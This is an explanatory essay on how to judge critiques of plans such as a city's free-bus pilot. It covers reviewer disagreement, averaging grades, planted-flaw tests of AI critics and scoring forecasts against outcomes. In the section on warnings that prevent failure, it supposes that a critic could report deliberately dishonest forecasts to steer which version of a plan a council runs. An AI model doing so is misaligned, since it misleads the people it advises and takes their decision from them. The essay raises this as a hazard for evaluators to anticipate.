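After the conference, Beygelzimer and colleagues showed committee leaders the other committee's reviews of the papers on which the two committees had disagreed. The leaders gave feedback on 99 of the 203 papers. In 48% of responses, they called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by their own decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee was right. Some disputes were about how much a limitation mattered. In others, one committee had found an incorrect proof or closely related earlier work that the other had missed.

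These disagreements call for different responses, and written reasons show which kind has occurred, which a score alone doesn't. If one adviser objects that the drivers' union has not agreed to the free-bus pilot, another can point to the signed agreement. If they differ over whether a missing refund is serious, the council needs to hear both reasons. Experts can also mark which of their grades were borderline. When Beygelzimer and colleagues stopped counting these cases as conflicts, the disagreement rate fell from 23.0% to 16.0%.

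Grant proposals are closer to plans than finished papers are, and reviewers at first appear to agree less about them. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated NIH's review process with 43 reviewers and 25 applications. They found no agreement about quality in either the scores or the written critiques. The outcome depended more on the reviewer than on the proposed research.

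Part of the problem was that reviewers converted the number of weaknesses into a score in different ways, although each reviewer was consistent, according to the researchers interviewed in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018). Grading each criticism separately avoids some of this problem, because the experts don't have to reduce a whole critique to one number. But anyone who combines the grades into an overall score still has to decide how to convert them.

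The 25 applications were also unusually alike. NIH had funded all of them, some immediately and others after revision (Biocompare, *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding*). *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* notes that several earlier studies with poor agreement had also used only the best applications, and that reviewers agreed more when applications covered the full range of quality. Reviewers seem to find it easier to agree that a proposal is weak than that it is strong. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding 81–82% of the time for poorer applications, but only 33–35% for the top-scoring ones.

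The same difficulty is likely when a panel compares leading AI models, whose critiques resemble one another. Experts may agree that a critique is useless but disagree about which of three competent ones is best. Adding a few deliberately poor critiques to the set would show whether the panel can at least tell those from the rest.

### Discussion can hide disagreement

Discussion can bring the members of a panel closer to one another without bringing them to a judgement that other panels share. In Carnes and Pier (2017), *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08 on Krippendorff's alpha, another statistic on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. After discussion, agreement within each panel rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05, no better than chance.

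Hesselberg and colleagues warn that social influence can produce this pattern. If a senior professor speaks first, the others may move their scores closer to hers without learning anything new about the proposal. A single consensus score then doesn't show how far apart the reviewers' initial scores were.

Funders sometimes find high agreement before any discussion. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports it for a large European research programme, both between independent reviewers and between their scores and the later consensus. But the problem with kappa for yes-or-no answers also arises with scores. Most of those proposals were strong, and reviewers who give nearly every proposal a similar high score will differ little even if they cannot rank them. One of the four Norwegian funders that Hesselberg and colleagues studied had both the smallest average difference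 between reviewers and the lowest reliability, because its scores covered a narrow range.

A panel can keep the benefits of discussion if each member submits grades and reasons first. The members can then discuss, correct factual mistakes and grade again, and the organiser can publish both rounds. If everyone's grade for the claim "the buses are full" rises after a driver produces passenger counts, the discussion supplied evidence. If the grades converge and nobody can name a new fact, the first round deserves more weight.

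An organiser who cannot convene a second panel may still be able to estimate what it would have decided. *The Review Lottery* (2026) simulated pairs of committees using a model of past decisions at the ICLR conference. With a set-up comparable to NeurIPS's, the simulated disagreement for 2021 matched the 23% that NeurIPS measured.

### When averaging helps

A more reliable way to reduce random disagreement is to average more independent grades. Hesselberg and colleagues measured the reliability of a single grant review as the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the applications. It ranged from 0.18 to 0.29. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of an average of k reviews when one review has reliability r:

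reliability of the average = kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

If r is 0.25, four reviewers give a reliability of 0.57 and nine give 0.75, which researchers often treat as the threshold for "good" reliability. The four funders used between three and five reviewers per application on average and would have needed between 8 and 14 to reach that threshold. The scientists in Kim and colleagues' study took seven minutes per rating. At that rate, nine experts would spend about 42 hours in total rating a critique with 40 criticisms.

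The formula assumes that reviewers' errors are independent, but ten transport planners who have never caught a bus with a pushchair may all overlook the same obstacle. If ten experts make independent errors of the same typical size, the typical error of their average is about 32% as large as one expert's. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the figure is about 74%, and even with a thousand experts it would be about 71%.

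In *Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions*, Doshi, Bell and colleagues (2025) compared how human experts and several language models ranked business models. They used two sets of 60 business models, one written by AI and the other submitted to a competition, and varied the prompts and roles they gave the language models. Individual AI evaluations were often inconsistent and biased, but when the researchers averaged many of them, the rankings tended to resemble the experts'.

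Averaging evidently removed much of the inconsistency. But the comparison covered only which business models were better, not whether anyone had correctly identified their flaws. The experts' ranking could also contain errors, which an AI model that matched the ranking would reproduce. AI models may also share blind spots, since the AI reviewers in the *Nature*-family study repeated one another's criticisms far more than human reviewers did.

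Averaging can also hide the judgement of the one person who is right. Suppose four advisers see no legal obstacle to the free-bus pilot, but a fifth, a transport lawyer, finds a clause in the bus company's contract that forbids it. Averaging their judgements would rate the obstacle as 20% valid, when the council should settle the question by reading the clause. Averages suit questions of degree, such as how much a weakness matters, better than questions that somebody can check.

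### Guessing that a machine wrote it

Hiding who wrote a criticism may not keep raters' opinions of AI out of their grades, because raters may guess whether an AI wrote it. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues tested how well experts can guess who wrote a research plan. For each of eight projects that physicists had conceived, one researcher and three AI models each wrote a one-page plan from the same title, background and goal.

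The organisers put all 32 plans into the same format and had ChatGPT correct the grammar of the human ones. Four senior physicists then guessed who had written each plan and scored it from 1 to 5. They recognised 79% of the AI plans and 72% of the human ones, though individual accuracy ranged from 59% to 88%. They took a tight five-step structure, round-number timelines and missing citations as signs of AI. One reviewer guessed "AI" partly because they had already guessed "human" twice.

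The physicists' scores show no sign of a strong prejudice. They gave the human plans an average of 3.52 and the AI plans 3.51. However, nobody knows what scores the plans deserved, so a small penalty for suspected AI authorship could have cancelled out a real difference in quality. The sample was also small, and the reviewers had co-written the study.

Two AI reviewers, Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT Pro 5.5, correctly identified whether a human or an AI wrote each plan. Both scored the AI plans about one point higher than the human ones, so averaging their scores did not remove the gap. The averages were 4.44 for AI plans and 3.53 for human plans. A related model that scored the plans before guessing who wrote them showed the same gap.

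Liu and colleagues interpret the gap as a bias towards AI-style writing. This interpretation fits the pattern of scores, as the gap was large for clarity and structure and smallest for whether the methods suited the goal. But the human scores can't be treated as correct answers, and the AI plans may really have been clearer. The study does establish that human and AI panels can give systematically different grades to the same plans.

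In *Evaluating AI-Generated Research Plans* (Dam and Glomann, 2025), eight researchers evaluated two plans for a study of young consumers without knowing that ChatGPT and Gemini had written them. Four preferred one plan, three preferred the other and one was neutral. Six were surprised to learn that both plans came from AI, and the researchers then began to attribute the same gaps and inconsistencies to the limitations of AI. Nobody scored the plans again, so we don't know whether the grades would have changed.

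Good blinding of critiques would mean rewriting human and AI criticisms in one format, with similar length and tone, and checking that their meaning hasn't changed. Raters should guess the source only after grading, and the organiser should report how often they were right. To measure prejudice directly, a researcher could label the same criticisms "human" for one randomly assigned group of raters and "AI" for another, then compare the grades.

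### Who belongs on the panel

Adding specialists to a panel does not necessarily produce agreement, even though they are the natural choice for judging whether a technical criticism is correct. Hesselberg and colleagues expected reviewers chosen for their subject expertise to disagree less than general panel members, but found that these reviewers disagreed about 15% more. This may be because experts notice more issues on which informed people legitimately differ, or because funders send them the most difficult applications.

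People also differ in which harms they notice. At NeurIPS in 2021, one set of committees flagged 23 of the duplicated papers for ethics review and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. In Dam and Glomann's study, one researcher who had served on a committee that evaluates proposals would have rejected a plan because of its thin section on ethics. Another praised the idea of recruiting participants through environmental groups, while a third warned that this would attract people who already cared about the environment. Both comments can be true, and how much each matters depends on whether the study lacks volunteers or typical consumers.

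The people a plan affects can contribute facts as well as preferences. A wheelchair user may know that the ramp on one bus route rarely works, which the planners' spreadsheet doesn't record. She may also give a broken ramp more weight than a planner would, and transport expertise can't show that she is wrong to do so. A panel for the free-bus pilot therefore needs passengers, drivers and residents as well as transport analysts, and all of them should be able to challenge the facts and set weights.

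Averaging conflicting weights into one answer key would hide the disagreement that the council most needs to see. In the free-bus example, Critic B scores far higher under the analysts' weights, but Critic A scores far higher under those of the councillor who prioritises existing passengers. Averaging the two sets of weights gives A 58% and B 42%, a modest lead that matches neither view.

*Which value aspects are relevant for the evaluation of medical devices?* offers a better model. It used a Delphi process, in which participants answer questionnaires over several rounds, and measured agreement within each stakeholder group. A council could do the same with its analysts and its passengers. If each group agrees internally but the two favour different critics, collecting more ratings will not resolve the disagreement, and the councillors will have to decide which group's priorities the bus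 service should serve.

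## Do AI critics notice weaknesses planted in a plan?

Experts often disagree about what is wrong with a plan. A researcher can avoid part of this problem by adding a weakness herself. She then knows it is there and can count how many critics notice it.

### How to plant a flaw

Suppose the city has repaired its free-bus plan, which now pays for the thirty extra drivers that the new timetable needs. The test has five steps:

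1. Copy the plan and make one change that weakens it. In one copy, the budget pays for only ten of the thirty drivers, a fatal flaw. In another, two pages give different dates for putting up the posters, a trivial one.
2. Write down what the flaw is and why it is one.
3. Have the critic review the original and each altered copy several times, because a model's answers vary.
4. Count the critiques that name the planted flaw as a flaw. "The plan employs ten drivers" doesn't count, but "ten drivers cannot run this timetable" does.
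5. Count how often the critic makes the same complaint about the original.

Without step 5, a critic that criticizes staffing in every plan would seem good at finding planted staffing flaws. Suppose it reports too few drivers in 14 of 20 critiques of the altered copy and in 9 of 20 critiques of the original. Its detection rate is 70%, but the planted flaw accounts for only 25 percentage points of that.

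The description from step 2 covers only the planted flaw, so the test cannot show whether the critic's other objections are right.

### Forty-two ways to weaken a grant proposal

Thorne and colleagues tested AI critics on six proposals from one university's computer science department to the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British research funder. They made 42 alterations, each targeting one of six aspects of quality: funding, timeline, the team's competence, alignment with the funding call, clarity and impact. One kept the total budget the same but cut staff time from 40% of a full-time post to 1%. Others stretched the project beyond the period the call allowed, replaced its beneficiaries with irrelevant ones or deleted the explanations of acronyms.

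The critic was GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model that anyone can download. To protect the proposals, the researchers used computers with no outside connection, which ruled out the leading commercial models. They tried three set-ups:

- *Single pass:* the model read the whole proposal and the call, then gave a score from 1 to 6 with reasons.
- *Section by section:* the model separately reviewed the scientific approach, the team, the resources and the ethics.
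- *Council of personas:* the model played five reviewers, such as a cost analyst and a methodological sceptic. They reviewed the proposal and ranked one another's reviews, and a chair combined the results.

Three other models judged whether each review identified the planted flaw or an obvious consequence of it, and the majority decided. They were told not to count complaints that would fit any proposal, which partly makes up for the lack of a comparison with reviews of the original.

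Across more than 7,000 reviews, the critics detected 21.2% of the planted flaws. The table shows detection rates calculated from the published verdicts, counting each partial detection as half.

| Aspect weakened | Single pass | Section by section | Council of personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment with the call | 36% | 53% | 32% |
| Funding | 27% | 39% | 31% |
| Timeline | 21% | 27% | 14% |
| Impact | 5% | 32% | 4% |
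| Team's competence | 9% | 13% | 9% |
| Clarity | 1% | 15% | 3% |

Reviewing section by section worked best, averaging 0.29 against 0.17 for each of the other set-ups. Its scores were also more consistent, with about half of their variation reflecting differences between proposals, compared with 14% for the single pass and 11% for the council. But it also generated at least five times as much text as the single pass, counting its reasoning, and scored proposals about 1.2 points lower. Some of its extra detections may therefore come from making more criticisms overall. Thorne and colleagues did not measure false alarms, which would be needed to check this.

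The council did no better than a single pass even though it processed about eight times as much text, possibly because the chair gave less weight to unusual comments. For example, if only the cost analyst notices that a researcher will spend 1% of her time on the project, the chair may discard that comment even though it is the most useful one. The council was also at a slight disadvantage because its runs at the model's highest reasoning setting took so long that the researchers stopped them a quarter of the way through.

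The critics did best on alignment, with an average of 0.41, but for this test the researchers altered the funding call and left the proposal unchanged. They might, for example, add a theme to the call that the proposal did not address. Critics caught this kind of change 70% of the time. Thorne and colleagues suspect that the model had seen many similar calls in training, so an odd requirement stood out. The result may be weak evidence of whether a critic would notice a planner misreading an ordinary call.

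The average detection rate for clarity changes was 0.06, and no review mentioned the changes to acronyms. Four experienced EPSRC reviewers had complained about unexplained acronyms before the experiment began. A model can often guess what an abbreviation stands for, and this one did not flag even random abbreviations. Some of the clarity changes were hardly weaknesses, though. One removed linking phrases such as "to bridge the gap", which few human reviewers would have mentioned either. No human reviewed the altered proposals, so nobody knows what a good detection rate would have been.

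### Valid criticisms about the wrong things

Thorne and colleagues also asked experienced EPSRC reviewers to grade 500 claims from reviews of two unaltered proposals. Humans had written 302 of the claims and the AI set-ups 198. The graders considered most of the AI claims valid, but they tended to agree more with the AI's praise than with its criticism. The correlation between how positive a claim was and how strongly graders agreed with it was 0.26 for human reviews and between 0.43 and 0.73 for the AI set-ups.

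The AI reviews also tended to focus on compliance. On ethics, they raised data governance, data-protection law and environmental sustainability, while the human reviewers mostly confirmed that the arrangements were adequate. Experienced reviewers tend to regard such details as too minor for a funding panel and concentrate on whether the project deserves public money. Similarly, an AI review of a council's plan could comment correctly on the privacy notice in its passenger survey but fail to mention the missing drivers.

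### Telling the critic to look

The prompt in the grant study asked for a score and a justification but did not tell the model to look for flaws, and such an instruction can make a large difference. In *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models maths problems that contained a contradiction or a mistake, such as a library where both 10% and 20% of the books are in German. When asked only to solve the problem, OpenAI's o4-mini pointed out the flaw 4.0% of the time. When the prompt also told it to check for errors, it did so 74.2% of the time. For GPT-4.1, the rate rose from 28.2% to 73.2%.

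These models could find most of the flaws but rarely mentioned them unasked. The gap is probably smaller for plans, because someone who requests a critique has already asked for problems, but it doesn't disappear. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro detected 12% of the astrophysics errors when asked in one sentence to write a referee report, and 37% when given 978 lines of instructions on what to check. Claude Opus 4.7 improved from 37% to 53%, while GPT-5.5 stayed at about 61%.

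Critics tested on LimitGen, a set of research papers with planted weaknesses, get a stronger hint because they are told which aspect of the paper to examine. Xu, Zhao and colleagues started with 500 papers on language processing (*Can LLMs Identify Critical Limitations within Scientific Research?*, 2025). Experts chose suitable weaknesses for each paper, such as too few comparison methods or an unsuitable dataset. GPT-4o edited the text to add them, and people checked the results, which left 1,000 examples.

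A critic could name up to three limitations and succeeded if at least one was of the right type. Humans succeeded 86% of the time and GPT-4o 52%. Access to related papers raised GPT-4o's rate by 12 percentage points, which suggests that it sometimes missed a weakness because it lacked information about what was normal in the field. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its score is mainly of historical interest, but the human result shows that a knowledgeable reader could spot most of these planted weaknesses.

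GPT-4o's 52% can't be compared directly with the 21.2% in the grant study, because GPT-4o had three attempts and was told where to look. Which kind of test is more useful depends on how people will use the critic. If officials are going to paste the free-bus plan into a chatbot and ask for feedback, the council needs to know what the model mentions without a hint.

### What newer models find

Among recent tests, *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) uses the material most like a plan. AI rewrote experiments from published machine-learning papers as proposals of about 1,000 words, then made a copy of each with one flaw in its method. An altered proposal might tune one method more carefully than its rival, which makes the comparison unfair. The change typically affected 2% of the text.

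Models compared the original and altered versions of 1,858 proposals and chose the sounder one, seeing each pair once in each order. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was right in both orders for 77.9% of the pairs, compared with 25% expected from guessing. But someone reviewing a plan rarely has a better version to compare it with. When Opus 5 scored each version separately, it scored the original higher in only 68.8% of a sample of pairs, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

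Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, tested models on much longer documents by planting errors in papers from eight subject areas, including econometrics and genomics. With a single prompt, the weakest model detected 14.7% of the errors and the strongest, GPT-5.5, detected 59.8%. A stronger model might therefore do much better than GPT-OSS-20B did on the grant proposals.

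Nguyen and colleagues found that reading a paper one passage at a time, while keeping a running summary, gave an advantage similar to that of the section-by-section set-up. GPT-5.5 detected 71.6% of the errors this way. The gain was larger for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a cheaper model, whose detection rate rose from 31.0% to 55.8%. Dividing up a long plan may therefore matter less as models improve.

Different models miss different errors. The six models that Nguyen and colleagues tested found 83.3% of the errors between them. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system, again GPT-5.5, caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The AI reviewers of *Nature*-family papers repeated one another, perhaps because they could list only five criticisms each, whereas GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on Litvak's ten papers.

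A planner would have to read all of those comments, and Litvak did not check how many were true. Zubeldia and colleagues also ran their critics on unaltered papers. For most systems, AI checkers judged fewer than 10% of the objections clearly false. False alarms could be more common for plans, because most of the errors in their test were in mathematics, numbers or citations, which are easier to check than a plan's staffing or timing.

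### Noticing a flaw but giving it too little weight

When models in *Tampered ML* chose the flawed proposal, they had often noticed the flaw. Ebadian and colleagues quote one model that called the exclusion of failed cases "a red flag" when the original proposal came first, but praised the same exclusion when the original came second. Other models accepted a flaw because the proposal described it openly or because it was common practice. Such a critic might accept a plan with only ten drivers if the planner explained in detail why ten are enough.

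On the harder pairs, models chose better when they first received separate reviews of the two proposals, with the problems sorted by severity. They also chose better when the prompt told them that one proposal contained a flaw.

Another way to test whether a critic takes a flaw seriously is to see if the flaw changes the whole review. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2025) altered AI research papers so that their conclusions no longer followed from their results, for example by presenting a correlation as a cause. They compared AI reviews of the original and altered versions by score, tone and number of comments about soundness. They also made harmless changes, such as switching to British spelling, to see how much the reviews varied without an added flaw. The faulty logic had no significant effect on the reviews.

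This is a stricter test than counting mentions, because a reviewer might mention a flaw and still recommend the paper. The models were older than Opus 5, but the 68.8% in *Tampered ML* suggests that newer models still often fail to lower a proposal's score for a flaw.

A critic can also reach the right verdict without identifying the flaw. FindTheFlaws is a collection of worked answers in subjects such as medicine, science and programming, in which experts have marked the errors. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) report in *FindTheFlaws* that GPT-4o was about as good as the strongest models at telling sound answers to hard science questions from flawed ones, but much worse at saying what the error was.

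Bad arguments for correct conclusions were particularly difficult to critique. In one set of programming examples, human experts identified the same error as the answer key only 26% of the time. Similarly, free buses could be a good idea even if the plan's forecast of car trips is wrong, and a critic who likes the idea may not examine the forecast closely.

### The limits of planted flaws

Researchers choose how hard the planted flaws are to find. Litvak found that models caught almost all of his first set of errors, so he planted subtler ones. Ebadian and colleagues removed the pairs that several models had solved easily. A detection rate of 71% therefore partly reflects the choice of flaws, and is weak evidence of how many real weaknesses a critic would find. Comparing critics on the same altered documents is more informative.

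Some planted flaws are not flaws. People with graduate training in machine learning checked a sample of the *Tampered ML* pairs, and the results imply that about 86% are valid. Among the checked pairs that three leading models had all failed, only 66% were valid. In many of the rejected cases, the checkers saw the change as a reasonable alternative or a trade-off. Because plans contain many trade-offs, this problem could be worse there. For example, paying for 25 drivers instead of 30 might be a sensible way to save money.

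AI models also wrote many of the planted flaws. Nguyen and colleagues warn that AI critics may find these kinds of mistakes easy to spot, so detection rates could overstate how well critics catch the errors that experts care about. Recchia and colleagues also acknowledge that deliberately introduced errors are somewhat artificial.

The original plan may already contain a weakness worse than the planted one. One of the six grant proposals, for example, had failed to win funding. If a critic spends its review on the real reason to reject a proposal and ignores the planted acronym, it has done its job but scores zero. Xu and colleagues tried to avoid this by excluding weak papers, so that the planted limitation would be the most serious one. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, two review tools that reported only their top five to ten comments caught fewer errors than most models did with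 a single prompt. The tools may have missed the errors, or found them and left them out as less important.

Omissions are hard to plant and hard to detect. Every system missed the same seven of Litvak's 100 errors, and all seven were deletions. In one paper, he had removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures, and no critic asked whether they had. But a researcher can only delete something that the planner thought of. If nobody at the city has considered what will happen when fares return after a year, the plan has no sentence about it to remove. The researcher would have to find a plan that deals with the problem and delete every trace of it, since a leftover budget line could reveal the answer.

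Finally, a detection rate doesn't measure whether a critic catches the flaws that matter most. Zubeldia and colleagues graded the errors they planted as subtle, clear or blatant, and most critics caught more of the blatant ones. But a subtle error, such as one wrong number in a budget, can do more damage to a plan than a blatant one. In the free-bus test, a critic that always catches the poster dates but never the missing drivers scores 50%, the same as one that always catches the missing drivers but never the poster dates. Weighting the two flaws by importance would give the second critic a higher score.

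Even if the flaws are weighted, a critic gets full marks for mentioning the drivers nineteenth, after the posters and the privacy notice. To test whether the critic can prioritize, the researcher could plant both flaws in the same copy, ask for the most serious problem first and see which one it names.

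## What can a plan's later outcome show about the critique?

Planted flaws test whether a critic notices problems that a researcher has thought of. Other problems appear only when somebody carries out the plan. If the city runs its free-bus pilot for a year, it will find out whether car trips fell, and councillors could then check which of the earlier critiques were right.

Such an outcome check needs four things:

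- *A dated critique.* The critic wrote it before anyone knew the result, and nobody has edited it since.
- *A specific mechanism.* "The pilot may disappoint" fits every kind of failure. "Commuters will find the rush-hour buses full and go back to their cars" fits only one.
- *An unchanged plan.* If the city buys more buses after reading the critique, the result belongs to a different plan.
- *A record of causes.* A count of car trips does not reveal whether commuters gave up at the bus stop.

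Suppose a critic warned the city that its rush-hour buses were already full. The pilot could end in several ways:

| What happens | What the council learns about the warning |
|---|---|
| Commuters cannot board, and most go back to driving | The problem was real, and it mattered |
| A car-park company halves its prices, which no critic foresaw, and car trips stay level | The pilot failed, but perhaps not because of the full buses |
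| The hospital staggers its shifts, which frees seats at rush hour, and car trips fall | The weakness was real, but luck removed it |
| The city hires more drivers because of the warning, and car trips fall | Very little, because nobody carried out the original plan |

Scoring the critic only by whether each plan failed or succeeded would give it credit in the second case and count its warning as wrong in the third and fourth.

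### Turning a criticism into a forecast

A critique is easier to check if it gives a probability for an observable event. Instead of "The buses are full," the critic could write "If the city adds no buses, there is a 70% chance that drivers will report leaving passengers behind on at least 5% of rush-hour journeys in March." The council then knows what to count, when to count it and under what condition the forecast applies.

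The usual way to mark such a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the result. The result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = (probability − result)²

Suppose a critic gives a 70% chance that the new timetable will miss its deadline, and it does. The score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If the timetable had been ready on time, the score would have been 0.49. Lower scores are better, and a critic who answers 50% to every question always gets 0.25.

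The Brier score from a single plan is weak evidence of how well a critic forecasts. If 70% is exactly the right probability for each of many plans, a critic who says 70% every time will average 0.21, where lower is better. That is only slightly better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. A critic who exaggerates and says 95% every time will average 0.27, but on any one plan that critic has a 70% chance of getting the better score.

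The critic's score also needs to be compared with a baseline. If 70% of the city's deadlines slip, anyone can get an average Brier score of 0.21 by forecasting 70% for every deadline, without reading the plans. A critic that has understood the plans should do better by identifying which deadlines will slip.

Forecasts about the same plan are rarely independent. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, describe how a forecaster could exploit related questions by betting on one winner of an election and making every other political forecast fit that guess. The forecaster would have a fair chance of either topping the ranking or failing at everything. Similarly, if ten forecasts all depend on whether the city can recruit drivers, they are closer to one test than to ten.

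Some criticisms, such as an objection to the plan's aims, cannot be turned into forecasts. The Brier score also does not account for how important each forecast is, so a critic could score very well by predicting minor problems such as late posters and misprinted leaflets. The forecasts need to be weighted by importance, as the criticisms did.

### How many plans would a study need?

Luck can decide the result of one pilot, but it should even out over many plans. Suppose an AI critic flags some plans as likely to fail. Later, 60% of the flagged plans fail, compared with 50% of the rest. The number of plans needed in each group to detect such a difference is roughly

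n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level, which means that if the critic's flags were worthless, the study would still find a difference 5% of the time. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With failure rates of 0.6 and 0.5, the formula gives about 385 plans per group, or 770 in total.

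No city will run 770 bus pilots. A funder that supports hundreds of projects a year could reach that number, but its projects would differ so much that "failure" might mean something different for each. The number of plans needed also depends heavily on how good the critic is. If flagged plans failed 70% of the time, 91 per group would be enough, while a rate of 55% would require about 1,560 per group. The study would also need to be larger if the critic flagged only one plan in five. Detecting the original 10-point difference would then take about 1,190 plans, 238 of them flagged.

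Recording why each plan failed reduces the number of plans a study needs. Suppose the critic flags plans for having too few staff, and staff shortages cause 15% of the flagged plans to fail but only 5% of the others. Other causes make 45% of each group fail, so the overall failure rates are 60% and 50%. A study that counts only staffing failures needs about 138 plans per group, because failures from other causes no longer add noise to the comparison.

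A plan's outcome can test a critique only if someone can tell the causes of failure apart. A bus pilot might face full buses, cheap parking and a drivers' strike in the same month, and the final report may emphasize the cause that is least embarrassing for the council. The city can partly deal with this by measuring each step of the predicted failure. It could count the passengers left behind by full buses, ask them how they travelled instead, and compare car traffic on routes with and without spare seats. If hardly anyone was unable to board, full buses did not cause the pilot to fail. The people who record the causes should not know what the critic predicted, because someone who has just read a warning about a driver shortage will tend to find one.

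### Knowing the result changes the grade

People tend to judge a decision by its outcome, even when the outcome is no evidence of how good the decision was. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add about five years to his life, although 8% of patients die from it. The students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died, though they knew the same odds as the physician in both versions. Across all the matched cases, decisions that ended well scored 0.70 points higher than those that ended badly.

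The original sample was tiny, but later work found the same effect. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) reports a new version of the study with 692 participants, none of whom saw both endings of the same case. The bias was larger in this version, and it appeared even among participants who had said that outcomes should not count.

Baron and Hershey think evaluators can make some use of outcomes. If an evaluator doesn't know what the planner knew, a disaster is some evidence that the planner overlooked something. People can also learn the odds from outcomes when similar decisions recur, so a council that has seen five other cities fill their buses but lose their commuters should take the warning more seriously. It is a mistake to count the outcome again after using it in these ways.

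A related problem is hindsight bias, where people who know a result overestimate how predictable it was. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of his 1975 article, Fischhoff had students read short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal, and estimate the probability of four possible endings. Some students were first told that one of the endings had happened, though most of these students were given a false ending. In all 24 comparisons, students gave an ending a higher probability if they believed it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. When another group was told to answer as if they did not know the ending, the increase was still 9.2 points.

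The reported ending also changed which facts the students considered relevant. The account included the statement that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who read that the British had won rated its relevance at 5.78 out of 7, while those who read that the Gurkas had won rated it at 4.11. This matters for grading critiques because relevance is close to importance. An analyst who knows that the free-bus pilot failed might give the full buses a weight of 5, but might have given them a 2 if the pilot had succeeded.

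The size of hindsight bias is uncertain. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online record of replication studies, lists one successful replication of the 1975 work and two failures. The successful replication had 890 participants and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. One of the failures, *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025), tested 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, with an estimated effect of 0.12 in an exploratory analysis.

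Keeping the outcome from graders takes so little effort that it is worth doing anyway. Experts can grade the validity and importance of each criticism when the critic submits it, and the grades can be sealed until the plan has finished. If the plan has already finished, experts can grade from the original documents without learning how it turned out. The outcome should be withheld from AI graders too. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, cites earlier reports that language models also shift their estimates after learning an outcome, and points out that telling a model to ignore information is different from withholding it.

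### Warnings that prevent the failure they predict

If the council hires more drivers because of a critic's warning and the pilot then succeeds, the warning looks like a false alarm. Forecasters face the same problem. According to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because public predictions can negate themselves.

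*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives a simplified example from the Covid-19 pandemic. If a forecaster predicts many infections, the government orders social distancing and few people are infected. If the forecaster predicts few infections, the government does nothing and many people are infected. No single forecast can come true, but the forecaster can correctly predict many infections without distancing and few with it.

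A critic of the free-bus plan could do the same by giving an 80% chance that commuters will be unable to board if the city adds no buses, and a 15% chance if it adds twenty. The city will follow only one of these courses, so only one forecast will be scored. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) notes that a predictor can influence which action people take by reporting some predictions dishonestly. A critic who dislikes the version with no added buses could say it is certain to fail, and if the council believed this, the city would never run that version and the forecast would never be tested.

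Another option is to seal the critique until the plan has finished. The critique then can't change the plan, but the council doesn't get the warning, which is hard to justify if the critic has spotted something dangerous. Researchers can also give the critique to some planners and not others, though this mainly tests whether the advice helps.

### Rejected plans have no outcome

The plans with the worst flaws often never start, so nobody learns whether they would have failed. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, in which an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives the example of bail, where judges learn whether defendants reoffend before trial only for the defendants they release. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes a similar problem in medicine, where estimates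 of a diagnosis's accuracy can be biased when doctors confirm the disease only in patients they chose to test.

For plans, the effect can make a good critic look useless. Suppose a critic flags 40 of 100 plans, and 32 of those would fail if carried out. Of the 60 unflagged plans, 30 would fail. The critic is informative, since 80% of flagged plans would fail, compared with 50% of the others. But the funder also notices the most obvious flaws and rejects 30 of the flagged plans, including 27 that would have failed. The other ten flagged plans go ahead, and five fail. The observed failure rate is therefore 50% in both groups.

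Researchers can estimate the missing outcomes in several ways, each of which depends on an assumption. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes reject inference, which lenders use to estimate how rejected applicants would have fared, based on the results of similar applicants who were accepted. This works only if the records include every relevant factor that influenced the decision. If a funder rejected a transport plan because the team did badly in the interview, but the records contain only budgets and timetables, the estimate will not account for the team's weakness.

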